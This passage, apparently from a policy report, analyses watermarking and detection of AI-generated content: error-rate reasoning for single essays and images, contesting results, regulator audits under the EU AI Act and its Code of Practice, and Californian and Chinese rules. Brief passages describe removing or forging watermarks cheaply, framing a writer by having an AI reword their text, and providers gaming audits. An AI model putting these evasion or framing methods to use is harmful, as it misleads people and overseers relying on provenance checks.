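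Google raises a different concern about competition in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, where Massin (2026) warns that more regulatory complexity could hinder Europe's aim of becoming more competitive. Google would benefit from lighter rules, but also from rules that lead other companies to adopt SynthID, so its position doesn't show which effect will be larger.

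### Models that anyone can run

Connecting detectors helps only if somebody marked the content. With open-weight models, the software that runs the model normally adds the watermark, rather than the model itself. Hof therefore compares the watermark to a setting that the operator can switch on or off for every prompt. Whoever runs the model can leave the mark out, and the developer can't prevent it.

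Hof tried to count the companies that offer open models as a service. Two directories had only about half their entries in common, and both lacked smaller companies he knew of. He thinks there are probably hundreds. Even if they all want to comply, they need some way to coordinate their keys. If every company used one key supplied with the model, a single detector would cover them all, but the key would be public and anyone could forge or remove the mark. If each company used its own key, checking content would again require many detectors.

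Developers can also train a pattern into the model, so that its output carries a mark without any special software. The Code's first draft suggested this method, called structural marking, for open-weight models, according to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025). Puccetti considers it the best fit for such models, but finds it less effective, robust and reliable than the alternatives. People who train an open model further may weaken the pattern. The final Code encourages model developers to make watermarking easy for the companies that run their models, but it can't make private users turn watermarking on.

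Open models that don't mark their output put firms that comply at a disadvantage. In the two-company example, each company earned 9 when both marked their output, because users had nothing to gain by switching. If those users could switch to a good open model without a mark, both companies' earnings could fall from 9 towards 7. A fine for unmarked output would not bring back users who run the model at home. The number of users who would leave is unknown. Open models cost nothing to download, but running a large one requires expensive hardware, and many customers care more about quality and convenience than about the mark.

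Compliance can also make a firm look worse than its competitors. Suppose a marked and an unmarked system each write 500 spam messages on a forum, and the detector for the marked system finds 400 of that system's messages. All the confirmed cases then come from the firm that complied. Friedl notes that malicious actors can choose systems that apply no mark, so the people watermarks identify will often be those with the least to hide. Because forensic detectors can also recognise unmarked output, he thinks providers should share responsibility for building them, which the Code leaves optional.

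The benefit of complying therefore depends on what other companies do. Hof observes that detecting a mark is useful even if many providers don't take part, but a missing mark is informative only if most of the AI content people encounter is marked. If unmarked models produced 30% of that content, perfect detectors for every other model would still miss that 30%.

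## Reading the result for a single document or image

A teacher with one suspicious essay or a fact-checker with one photograph can use only the detectors that exist now, most of which recognise only one provider's mark. How much they can conclude from a result depends on the detector's error rates, how common marked documents are, and what their authors used the AI for.

### Checking one item

The first step is to find out which detectors are available. Anyone can use the public checkers on a picture or recording. A teacher can use Anthropic's or OpenAI's text detector on an essay only if the provider has approved the school. A court may have to order the provider to run the test.

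The item's age matters too. Claude's text carried no watermark before August 2026, and providers had until December 2 to make older models comply with the AI Act, as Axios notes. If an essay already had its present wording in June 2026, a positive result from Claude's detector must be an error.

For a file, the next step is to look for signed metadata, preferably in the earliest available copy, because later copies are more likely to have lost it. According to OpenAI, C2PA metadata can include which tool created the file and when. A watermark usually provides less detail, but a file without metadata should still be checked for one.

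A dedicated page is safer than a chatbot for that check. The fact-checking site Lead Stories (2026) tested Gemini's built-in check in July and found that it mixed up the results for different images in the same chat. Gemini also recognised only Google's content at the time, so anyone with an OpenAI image had to use OpenAI's page.

The user should then save the exact file or text, the name of the detector, the time and the result. Companies can update a detector without notice, so Epoch AI specified that its error rates apply to the versions available in June 2026.

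The last step is to look for evidence that doesn't depend on a mark. For an essay, this could be earlier drafts, the document's version history or a conversation with the student about the argument. A forensic detector can also help. In Epoch AI's test, counting "Mixed" verdicts as detections reduced the share of style imitations missed by Pangram from 10.1% to 6.1%, and by GPTZero from 10.8% to 8.8%. Examiners' impressions may be a poor substitute. Anda Bologa, writing for the think tank CEPA, cites University of Reading researchers who submitted exam answers written entirely by AI to real assessments and found that 94% went undetected.

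### Two disputes over images

In early January 2026, a supposed whistleblower on Reddit accused an unnamed food delivery company of exploiting its drivers. The post received nearly 90,000 upvotes in four days. The Verge ran the 586-word post through several detectors and got conflicting results, according to Slashdot's *Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an AI Scam*. Copyleaks, GPTZero and Pangram rated the text as probably AI-generated, while ZeroGPT and QuillBot rated it as human.

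A watermark in an image was more useful. Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* recounts that the whistleblower had sent its reporter a picture of an employee badge. Gemini found Google's watermark and answered, "Most or all of this image was edited or generated with Google AI." A real employee might have used Google's AI to hide a name, so the watermark alone did not prove that the badge was fake. The reporter asked for the man's name and a LinkedIn profile. He refused, and a few hours later he deleted his account on the messaging service Signal. Jones (2026), in *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction*, reports that some news outlets had given the allegations credibility before journalists exposed the hoax.

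Later that month, the same kind of check caused confusion. The White House posted a picture on X in which the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong appeared to weep during her arrest. The Intercept (2026) based its first report on a SynthID check that pointed to Google's AI. Its *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* (2026) describes further checks that contradicted one another. It remained unclear whose AI had altered the picture, but it was clear that someone had altered it, because the original photograph was available for comparison and an attorney who had been at the arrest said that Levy Armstrong had been calm.

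### How likely a result is to be right

Suppose a text detector has a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, roughly what OpenAI reports for short psychology passages. A school checks 1,000 essays, of which 100 carry the mark. The detector flags 80 of these and 9 of the 900 others, so 80 of the 89 flagged essays, or about 90%, carry the mark. The false positive rate is the share of unmarked essays that the detector flags, so a rate of 1% does not mean that 99% of flagged essays are marked.

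If only 10 of the 1,000 essays carry the mark, the detector flags 8 of them and about 10 of the other 990, so a positive result is now right only 45% of the time.

Editing weakens the evidence further. If students replace a quarter of the words and the detection rate falls to 17%, the detector flags 17 of 100 marked essays and, as before, 9 of 900 unmarked ones. A positive result is then right 65% of the time. Of the 974 essays with a negative result, 83 originally had the mark, or 8.5%, which is only slightly below the 10% before the test.

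| Essays that carry the mark | Detection rate | A positive result is right | Marked despite a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 90% | 2.2% |
| 1% | 80% | 45% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 17% | 65% | 8.5% |
| 1% | 17% | 15% | 0.8% |

A positive result multiplies the odds that an essay carries the mark by the detection rate divided by the false positive rate. If the detection rate is 80% and the false positive rate is 1%, the factor is 80. When 10% of essays carry the mark, a positive result turns odds of 1 to 9 into 80 to 9. Lowering the false positive rate can greatly increase this factor. In the green-list example, a threshold of 122 favoured words gave a detection rate of 83% and a false positive rate of about 0.1%, a factor of 830. With the same 10% of essays marked, a positive result from that detector is right about 99% of the time.

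Nobody knows the true share of marked essays, so the teacher has to estimate it. An essay that doesn't sound like the student's other work is more likely to carry the mark than one from a routine check of the whole class. But a teacher who has already used the unusual style to make this estimate can't count it again as confirmation of the result.

A second test helps only if it uses new evidence, such as another passage from a long essay. Suppose that 1% of essays carry the mark, and that those essays carry it throughout. The probability that an essay is marked is 45% after one passage tests positive and 98% after two do. However, the teacher has to decide in advance how many passages to test and count the negatives too. Someone who tests ten passages and reports any positive will wrongly flag nearly 10% of unmarked essays.

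A negative result from one provider's detector is no evidence against another provider's involvement. Suppose 10% of essays carry Claude's mark, 20% come from other AI systems, and students wrote the remaining 70% themselves. After a negative result from Claude's detector, the probability that an essay carries Claude's mark falls from 10% to about 2%, and the probability that it came from another AI rises slightly, from 20% to 22%.

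Even the right provider's detector can miss AI-generated content. ChatGPT doesn't mark text by default outside the EU, so OpenAI's detector would normally miss an essay that an American student generated with ChatGPT. Mixing Claude's text with other writing can also hide the mark, according to Anthropic. Some older Claude models may not mark text reliably if a developer changes the settings that control word choice.

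### Authorship and processing

A correct positive result shows only that the provider's system probably helped produce the text. Anthropic acknowledges that its watermark cannot distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this".

The strength of the mark depends on how many words the AI chose. In the green-list example, each word the AI picks adds 0.14 to the expected count of favoured words. If the AI replaces 20 words in a person's 200-word passage, the expected count rises from 100 to about 103, far below the threshold of 117. The AI would have to choose about 120 of the 200 words for the expected count to reach the threshold. Light proofreading will therefore often go undetected. An AI translation carries the full mark because the AI chooses every word, even if a person did all the research and reasoning.

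The AI Act does not require providers to mark the results of standard editing. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2026 list grammar correction and translation among the exceptions, according to Search Engine Journal's *Claude’s Watermark Confirms AI Output, Not Authorship*. But according to The Next Web (2026), Anthropic builds the watermark into the model, which applies it regardless of the task. The detector can therefore flag a text that the law does not require anyone to mark.

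Bologa thinks this is a particular problem for people who write in a second language. In her example, an analyst spends a week researching a subject and building an argument, then asks an AI to make the English sound natural. The AI may choose every word, and an employer who sees only the positive result could conclude that the analyst did not write the report.

This kind of use can matter as much as the detector's error rate. In the first example, a positive result was right 90% of the time. If a third of the correctly marked essays were students' own work that an AI had translated or polished, only 60% of positive results would identify an essay that an AI had drafted.

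Earp and three colleagues (2026) argue in *Watermarks are not the solution* that even a perfect detector might be a poor guide to how much a person contributed intellectually. This is a strong objection to using watermarks to judge authorship, but it matters less where the rules forbid any use of AI, as in some exams. Elsewhere, the rules may be unclear, and a detector can't settle a dispute about what a student was allowed to do. Palmer (2026) writes in *What’s Really Fueling Higher Ed’s AI “Witch Hunt”?* that universities have no consensus on what separates acceptable AI assistance from dishonesty, and that many academics are reluctant to disclose that they use AI.

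A positive result for an image has similar limits. OpenAI warns that its checker does not confirm that content is accurate or in the right context, or identify who created it or why. If a news photographer used ChatGPT to remove a speck of dust from a picture, the picture would carry the mark but could still show a real event.

The mark may also be forged. Search Engine Journal reports that researchers at ETH Zurich queried a watermarked model through its public interface and learned enough about the pattern to remove or imitate it. This cost less than $50 and succeeded more than 80% of the time on average. The researchers did not test Claude's watermark.

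Framing someone can be even easier. An accuser could ask Claude to reword the victim's text and present the new version as the original. The mark would be genuine, and nobody could tell from it who made the request, because it contains nothing that identifies a user. Before a positive result counts against a writer, someone has to confirm that the tested text is the one the writer submitted.

### Contesting a result

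Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism and AI checker, rated an essay by a student at Adelphi University in New York as 100% AI-generated. The student denied it, and two other detectors rated the essay as entirely human. In January 2026, a New York court annulled the finding, according to The Straits Times' *Fuss over AI detectors in university assessments is unnecessary* (2026).

A second opinion was possible because these were forensic detectors. A watermark with a secret key would have ruled that out. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* also warns that it is unclear how much weight a court should give a watermark test.

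| | Private detection | Restricted detection | Public detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can repeat the test | Only the provider | The provider and approved organisations | Anyone, including the writer |
| Who knows the threshold | The provider, unless it discloses it | The provider, unless it discloses it | The same for a hosted service; everyone if users run the detector themselves |
| How the writer can contest the finding | Ask the provider for a new test, or ask a court to order one | Also ask an approved organisation to repeat the test | Test drafts, older essays and other texts of known origin |

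With private detection, the accuser and the writer both depend on the provider to run the test, so an accusation will rarely be based on a watermark. With restricted detection, an accused student without access could ask an approved researcher to repeat the test, but the researcher doesn't have to help. The repeat would also use the same detector, so it could reveal a mistake in how the school ran the test but not a false positive.

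With public detection, a student can check for false positives without knowing the detector's threshold, by testing essays written before the provider began marking text. These essays cannot contain the provider's watermark. If the detector flags 2 of 20, the student has good reason to doubt that its false positive rate is really 1%, because a detector with that rate would flag two or more less than 2% of the time.

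Public access to a detector doesn't help a writer whose essay carries the mark because of permitted AI editing. That writer has to show what the AI did, and ArentFox Schiff advises people who use AI to document where and how they used it. A draft saved before the editing would be better evidence than running the detector again.

### Signed results and confidentiality

A dispute may continue long after the test, so both sides need a reliable record of the result. Providers that sign the EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* must let users download the result in a digitally signed format (Sub-measure 2.1.2). The record must include at least a hash of the submitted content, an identifier for the detector and a timestamp. The provider must also indicate, as far as technically feasible, whether the result comes from metadata, a watermark or another technique.

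Suppose a school tests an essay and keeps the signed record. Months later, a court can hash the school's copy of the essay, compare it with the hash in the record, and verify the provider's signature. If the hashes match and the signature is valid, the provider's detector gave this result for exactly this text at the stated time. A screenshot would prove much less, because anyone can edit it.

The hash matches only an exact copy. Changing a single quotation mark breaks the match, so the school has to keep the text exactly as submitted. The provider can't supply a copy later because it has to delete the content right after the test.

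A signature also proves who issued the result, but not that the result is right. The Code doesn't require the record to state the detector's threshold, false positive rate or version. The record doesn't show how many other passages the school tested before it found one that the detector flagged. A proof like PVMark's could at least confirm that the provider used the key it had committed to, but the Code doesn't require one.

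The student may not see the record, because these rules apply to providers and don't oblige a school or employer to share a result with the person it accuses. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) makes clear that the Code is voluntary, so providers outside it don't have to issue signed results.

The Code's privacy rules (Sub-measure 2.1.3) require providers to treat submitted content as sensitive, keep it confidential during transmission and storage, and use it only for detection, with narrow exceptions such as preventing abuse. For security, providers may keep minimal data, such as traffic logs, for a limited period.

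The provider still sees the document. A journalist with a leaked memo about an AI company might have to submit it to that company to find out whether the company's system wrote it. The journalist can't verify that the company deleted the memo, and the company may see from its traffic log that a newspaper ran a test that day. The Code allows providers to avoid this problem by publishing software that people run on their own machines, but it doesn't require them to.

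Deletion also makes it harder to detect tampering. If someone submits one slightly altered version of a text after another, the provider can't compare them unless it keeps some record of each. It could keep fingerprints, as Google's public portal does for 24 hours, but these might also let it recognise a confidential document it has seen before.

Users can reduce the risk by hiding sensitive details before submitting content. The Code requires detectors to tolerate local changes, such as blurred faces. Removing names from a text should also have little effect on detection. If a watermark combines its key with the previous three tokens, replacing five one-token names in a 400-token memo affects at most 20 of the detector's 400 tests. The signed result will match only the redacted version, so the journalist needs to keep both versions to show a court how they correspond.

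## Supervising providers as a regulator

A regulator can generate hundreds of test samples and demand documents from the provider, so it can measure a detector's error rates, which a teacher checking one essay has to take on trust. The regulator has to establish that the provider marks its output, that the detector works as well as claimed, and that everyone entitled to use the detector gets access on fair terms. How much it can check without the provider's help depends on who may run the detector.

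### What a regulator can verify

If detection is private, a regulator can generate text through an ordinary account, but only the provider can test it for the mark. The provider therefore knows which samples belong to the audit and reports on its own performance. Even a live demonstration may prove little. Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watermarking*, point out that with most watermarks one can take a finished image and construct a key that finds a mark in it. A provider could use such a key to appear to recognise images it never marked, unless it had committed to its key beforehand, as PVMark requires.

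With restricted detection, a regulator that has access can submit marked and unmarked samples in random order and count the errors itself. It can't see how the provider treats other applicants, so it also needs the provider's records of applications and refusals, which it can compare with what the applicants report.

With public detection, anyone can repeat the audit, and refusals are hard to hide. A hosted detector still requires some trust, because the provider could treat the regulator's account differently from others or change the detector after the audit. If people run the detector on their own machines, the regulator can keep a copy of the version it tested and compare it with the one in circulation.

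A detector that returns only yes or no doesn't show whether it missed an output because the generator failed to add the mark or because the mark was too weak to reach the threshold. The scores would show which. In the green-list example, the detector flags 200-word passages with at least 117 favoured words. Unmarked passages average 100 favoured words, while marked passages that fall short of the threshold average about 114. If the missed outputs average 100, the provider has to repair its generator. If they average 114, it has to strengthen the mark or accept more false positives. With a hosted yes-or-no detector, the regulator has to ask the provider for these scores.

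### The duty in Article 50(2)

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text to ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

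The paragraph doesn't specify who must be able to detect the mark or how often the detector may be wrong. A provider could argue that output is detectable even if only the provider can recognise it. But Article 50(5) weakens this argument, because it requires the information to be given clearly to the people exposed to the content.

The duty has applied to new systems since August 2, 2026, and to systems already on the market since December 2. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, 3% would be €300 million.

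National market surveillance authorities, which also check the safety of ordinary products, assess whether providers comply. The European Commission published guidelines for them on July 20. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the guidelines as non-binding but meant to shape enforcement across the EU. They had no formal effect at first, because under the Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) they would apply only once formally adopted, after translation into all the EU's languages. By November 5, the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) described them as adopted and available in 23 languages.

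The Code of Practice of June 2026 gives providers a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance. The Commission found the Code adequate in an opinion dated July 8, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, reached the same conclusion in its assessment of July 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board adopted Code of Practice* (2026). The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* explains that adherence to a code without such an assessment would carry less legal weight.

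A signatory can still break the law, since the Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Providers that don't sign must show that their own measures are adequate, and national authorities may judge the same measures differently. For example, the November 18 update of the European Commission's *Strong backing for the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026) does not list ByteDance as a signatory.

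According to the Commission's questions and answers on the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they follow the Code. The Commission's November updates on the guidelines and the signatories mention no enforcement cases. Authorities have had four months to examine new systems and only a few days to examine older ones.

### The Code's rules on access

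The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* fills the gap that Article 50(2) leaves about who can detect the mark. Signatories must provide a detector for every marking method they use (Sub-measure 2.1.1), in at least one of three forms:

- a public specification from which anyone can build a detector
- software that people can run themselves
- an online service that other programs can query

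The first two let an authority test samples without showing them to the provider. But publishing a working detector for a secret-key watermark can reveal the key, so the providers of the main text watermarks offer detection only as a service.

Providers must offer the detector for free, except that those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge some heavy users if the detector is expensive to run. Authorities never pay and can make unlimited queries, so they can plan an audit with tens of thousands of samples without negotiating a price.

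Who else gets access depends on who may see the content (Sub-measure 2.1.2). If the general public may see it, they must be able to use the detector. If a company uses an AI system only internally and has effective safeguards to keep the output from leaving the company, the provider can limit the detector to the people who see that output.

The main exception is for free-form text, meaning plain text without a file that could carry metadata. Providers must watermark this text if it is longer than 200 tokens, but they may limit access to the watermark detector to verified experts with a legitimate need, to the extent that the detector is less reliable and could mislead people. These experts include authorities, media, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and civil society groups. The restriction must end once better detectors become the state of the art.

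This exception gives providers mixed incentives. High detection rates help a provider show that it complies with Article 50(2), but they also weaken its case for keeping the detector closed. A company that prefers a closed detector, perhaps because it fears losing users, has little reason to publish evidence that its detector is good enough for everyone to use. An authority that measures the error rates itself doesn't have to rely on the provider to say when the exception should end.

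Fair access is harder to supervise than accuracy, because the Code leaves much of the procedure to the provider. It doesn't set a deadline for deciding on an application, define how a provider should verify an expert, or require a reason for refusing one. Suppose a provider approves 45 of 50 universities but only 25 of 50 newsrooms. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but it could mean that the provider is rejecting critical journalists or that more newsrooms than universities sent incomplete forms. The authority would have to read the applications to find out which.

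The Code also requires a signatory to give the authorities any detector it developed itself if it stops offering the detector without replacing it, for instance because the business closes (Sub-measure 2.1.4). The authorities can then identify old content when necessary, but the public loses access. The rule doesn't cover a small company that relied on another firm's detector, and a bankrupt company may have no engineers left to explain how its system works.

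### Who tests the detector

Signatories must test their marks and detectors before putting a system on the market and regularly afterwards (Measure 4.2). They must measure error rates on content of different lengths and subjects, including content their own system did not generate (Measure 3.2). They must also test the marks and detectors against ordinary changes, such as compression, cropping, paraphrasing and translation, and against deliberate removal and forgery (Measure 3.3).

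The Code requires low error rates but sets no minimum detection rate and no maximum false positive rate. Until there are recognised benchmarks, it lets providers use their own. They may invite independent experts to help but don't have to. Providers can therefore keep reporting their results at different false positive rates, as OpenAI and Mistral do, which leaves an authority unable to compare those results.

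An authority can ask for the provider's compliance documents and for access to both the marking system and the detector, if it gives reasons and needs them for its work (Measure 4.4). The authority must protect trade secrets. This access is the best way to find out why a detector missed an output, because the authority can inspect how the generator adds the mark instead of guessing from the detector's results.

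### Auditing a claimed detection rate

Suppose a provider claims that its text detector finds 95% of marked outputs. An authority generates 300 new outputs through ordinary accounts and submits them, and the detector flags 270. If the claim were true, the expected number would be 285, with a standard deviation of √(300 × 0.95 × 0.05) = 3.77. The result is

(285 − 270) / 3.77 ≈ 3.97

standard deviations short. A detector that really found 95% would do this badly in only about 3 of 10,000 such audits. The true rate for these outputs is probably between 86% and 93%.

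The provider might reply that the authority tested the wrong kind of text. Suppose the detector finds 95% of ordinary prose but only 80% of mathematics, where the model has fewer words to choose from. If 200 of the outputs are prose and 100 are mathematics, the expected number of hits is 190 + 80 = 270, which is what the authority found. Before the audit, the provider should therefore have to state which lengths, subjects, languages and model settings its claim covers, and the false positive rate at which the claim holds. An authority testing ChatGPT also has to use an EU account, because OpenAI doesn't mark text by default elsewhere.

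A regulator that samples 300 outputs can detect a shortfall of five percentage points but could easily miss a smaller one. If the true rate were 93% and the regulator accepted the usual 5% risk of wrongly accusing a provider, it would detect the shortfall less than half the time. To detect it four times out of five, the regulator would need about 820 outputs.

Measuring the false positive rate requires much larger samples because false positives are rare. The authority needs text that certainly lacks the mark, such as articles published before the provider began marking. Suppose it wants to show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 0.1%. If the true rate were 0.1%, the probability that the detector flags none of n unmarked texts would be 0.999ⁿ. This falls to 5% at n = 2,995, so the authority must test about 3,000 texts without an error. If the detector makes one error,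 the number rises to about 4,740.

If the authority required a perfect result on 3,000 texts, good detectors would often fail. A detector with an actual false positive rate of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, would flag at least one text 78% of the time. With 30,000 texts, the authority could allow up to 20 errors with the same confidence, and this detector would pass about 92% of the time. The larger audit costs little more if the texts come from an archive and queries are free.

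### Samples the provider has already seen

A detector can do well on familiar samples and worse on new ones. A provider that knows which texts an authority will use can adjust its detector until it passes the test. A provider that keeps a log of its outputs could also recognise them from the log without finding the watermark. The Code allows logs to supplement a watermark but not to replace it, and the detection result should, where feasible, show whether the log or the watermark produced it.

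An authority can make such shortcuts harder by cutting the first sentence from each output and changing a few words. A search for exact copies will then fail, but most of the watermark will remain. A provider that logs fingerprints might still recognise the edited text, so the authority may also have to inspect the system. It should buy access as an ordinary customer would, because a provider could use a stronger watermark for accounts it knows belong to a regulator. The EU's Market Surveillance Regulation, which also applies to AI systems, lets authorities acquire samples under a cover identity.

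To check whether a provider has tuned its detector to past audits, the authority can compare detection rates on old and new samples of the same kind. Suppose the detector flags 285 of 300 outputs from an earlier audit and 270 of 300 new ones. The gap is 5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.15 points. If both sets were equally difficult, a gap this large in favour of the old samples would occur only about once in a hundred comparisons.

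The Code asks providers to keep test data separate, where possible, from the data used to train and develop "the AI system", but it doesn't mention the detector. A provider that takes this literally could use the same texts to set the detector's threshold and measure its accuracy. The benchmarks the Code anticipates would make providers' results comparable, but publishing the samples would let providers prepare for them. An authority could avoid this by publishing the method and the mix of samples in advance, then drawing new samples for each audit.

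### The Californian and Chinese rules

California and China also require providers to mark AI output, but their rules differ from the EU's in what content they cover and who has to look for the mark.

| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must mark output | Providers of any size | Providers whose system has more than 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users | Providers of AI services |
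| Content covered | Text, images, audio, video | Images, audio, video | Text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes |
| Who looks for the mark | Anyone with the provider's detector; for free-form text, possibly only verified experts | Anyone with the provider's detector; large platforms from 2027 | Platforms that distribute content |
| Applies since | August 2, 2026; older systems December 2, 2026 | August 2, 2026 | September 1, 2025 |

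The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), passed as SB 942 and amended by AB 853 in 2025, makes the public detector a legal requirement instead of part of a voluntary code. The detector must be free, accept an uploaded file or a link, and work with other software. It must report which system made the content if the mark contains this information, but it must not report anything that could identify the user. Officials can use it like anyone else, so they don't have to ask for access before an audit.

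The provider's own tool must be able to detect the hidden mark. Read literally, the Act makes every unedited image that the tool misses a violation, although no detector is perfect. The Act sets no acceptable detection rate and doesn't mention false positives. Providers can limit access to the tool to deal with "demonstrable risks to the security or integrity" of their AI system. Limiting queries to protect the mark might qualify, but the wording refers only to the AI system.

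Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and every day counts as a separate violation, so a provider that offered no detector for a year would owe about $1.8 million, a small sum for a large AI company. Only the state's Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsels can sue for the penalty. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) notes that there is no private right of action, so a newspaper that cannot get the detector to work has to persuade one of these officials to act.

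*California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), published by Senator Josh Becker's office, includes a statement from the chairs of the group that wrote the EU Code's rules for providers, calling those rules aligned with California's. The two sets of rules are close for images and sound. But California requires neither a mark nor a detector for text, so this law would give a California official no basis for auditing ChatGPT's text watermark.

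China relies less on the provider's detector. Article 3 of its rules, in Sidley's translation, *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), distinguishes explicit labels, which people can perceive, from implicit ones. According to Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content*, the implicit label is metadata that includes the provider's name and an identifier for the content. Platforms must classify content as confirmed AI content if they find an implicit label, possible if there is none but the user declares it AI-generated, and suspected if they find other signs of AI.

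Accounts differ on how much detection platforms must do. ocpl's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* says that they must detect all three groups. But Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* summarises an official at China's internet regulator as saying that detection is not mandatory, to keep costs manageable. Both can be right if platforms have to check for metadata and user declarations but don't have to run a forensic detector on everything else.

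This system is easier to supervise in one respect, because an official can check it without a secret key. The official can open a file and read its metadata, or upload a labelled video and see whether the platform tells viewers that AI made it. But metadata is easily lost. Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) reports that DeepSeek, the video platform Douyin and other large companies took steps to comply. This is evidence that they added labels, but it doesn't show how many labels survive as content spreads.

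California will add similar duties on January 1, 2027. Social media, file-sharing and mass messaging platforms and search engines with more than two million monthly users will have to check for provenance data in standard formats and show users what they find. They must not knowingly remove this data if keeping it is technically feasible. An official could then test one platform with files from many AI providers, instead of using each provider's detector.

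### Laws that require a mark but no detector

Many proposed laws leave out detection. Fábrega and colleagues analysed 49 policy documents from the United States and the EU, published between January 2022 and January 2025. Of these, 43 were bills or laws, and only seven had passed. Two researchers classified what each document required, and the team compared the requirements with what the technology can do.

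Fourteen bills required some form of hidden mark, but only two, both from California, mentioned how anyone would detect it. Fábrega and colleagues observe that under a literal reading of the others, a provider could comply by using a watermark that nobody can detect. A regulator would then be unable to check whether the provider was marking its content at all.

The bills also tended to apply their requirements to every output, while researchers define watermarks by how they perform under stated conditions. If a user asks for a single vowel, there are only five possible answers, which leaves no room for a watermark. The EU Code avoids this problem by exempting very short texts. Ten of the 43 bills and laws mentioned robustness, but none of them mentioned false positives or forgery, although both can lead an authority to blame the wrong company.

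Laws may also require more information than a mark can hold. California's Act lists the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and an identifier, while image watermarks often have room for only a few hundred bits. But the Act accepts a link to a permanent website with these details, and a short code could serve as the link.

Seven bills would have banned anyone from removing a mark. Compressing an image can remove one by accident, and testing how well a mark survives means trying to remove it. Under these bills, an independent auditor could break the law by running the tests a supervisor needs. The EU Code instead has providers prohibit deliberate tampering with metadata in their terms of use, with exceptions for purposes such as security audits and research.

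The study predates the Code, which now requires detectors, error measurements and tests against forgery. But Fábrega and colleagues also found it unclear how authorities would establish a violation, and the Code only partly resolves this. In the audit above, 270 hits out of 300 showed that the provider's claim of 95% was wrong. But neither Article 50(2) nor the Code sets a minimum detection rate, so the result did not show that a rate of 90% breaks the Article. To establish a violation, the authority would have to argue that the state of the art is better, using results from other providers that may have tested different texts at different thresholds.

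### A detector as a condition of release

An alternative is to settle these questions before a system reaches the public, as Alistair Knott, Dino Pedreschi and colleagues proposed in *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms as a condition for public release* (2023). A developer would have to demonstrate a reliable detector for its model's output before release, and the public could use the detector to check any item. Pedreschi later became a vice-chair of the working group that wrote the Code's rules for providers.

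A strong argument for making a working detector a condition of release is that no watermark detector can recognise content a system produced before marking began. The condition also shifts the burden of proof to the provider, which has to show that its detector works and bears the expense of any delay. After release, an authority would have to collect evidence that the detector is inadequate while the provider continued to earn money.

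*The Indicator Guide to AI labels* (Mantzarlis, 2025) describes the existing rules as a "grand bargain" in which developers can build general-purpose tools fairly freely but must invest in transparency. The Code goes a little further towards Knott and Pedreschi's proposal. Signatories must test their detectors before a system goes on the market, and the Code encourages companies that supply models to others to provide a detector before releasing the model. But the provider judges its own results, and no authority has to approve them.

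It is hard to decide how good a detector must be. If text detectors had to find most outputs after someone replaced a quarter of the words, OpenAI's would fail, judging by the company's own tests. If they only had to recognise long, unedited passages, several could pass, but people might overestimate what approved detectors can do. Separate requirements for each medium and kind of editing would help, if the authority publishes the measured rates with each approval.

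Open-weight models are a harder problem because a developer could demonstrate an excellent detector and then publish a model whose users switch the watermark off. Fábrega and colleagues write that every existing watermark for open models is trivial to remove, and that a durable one may not be possible. A strict condition could therefore amount to a ban on publishing such models, while a lenient one would achieve little. California's rule is narrower: from 2027, websites that offer AI systems for download may not knowingly provide ones that don't add the required marks. The rule doesn't stop people from changing a system after they download it, and it doesn't affect copies already in circulation.

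Some developers would also object that a public detector helps people remove the mark. The experiments by Milis and colleagues give this objection little support if the detector answers only yes or no and limits queries. The cost to small developers is a more serious concern, because a company would have to pay for the tests before its product earned any income. Shared watermarks and detectors would reduce this cost but make developers more dependent on suppliers.

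Finally, a test before release can quickly become outdated because providers often change how they run a model without releasing a new one. Speculative decoding, for example, sharply lowered the detection rate of SynthID-Text in Meta's experiments. A provider that adopted this technique a month after passing the test could still point to its approval while its detector missed much more of the marked text. Approval would therefore have to lapse after significant changes to how the provider generates or marks content, and authorities would still need to audit the system with new samples.

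## Measuring how much published content is AI-generated

Once an audit has established a detector's error rates, researchers can use the detector to estimate how much published news, research or music is AI-generated, even if it is too unreliable to judge a single item. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review in October 2026, after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. For the author, who denies using AI, it matters whether the detector was right about this one story. Someone counting the AI-generated stories in a collection of 100,000 can correct the total knowing only how often the detector is wrong overall.

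### Correcting the flagged share

The flagged texts are a mixture of AI texts that the detector caught and human texts that it flagged by mistake. Let s be the true share of AI texts, d the detection rate and p the false positive rate. The flagged share f is then

f = s × d + (1 − s) × p,

and solving for s gives

s = (f − p) / (d − p).

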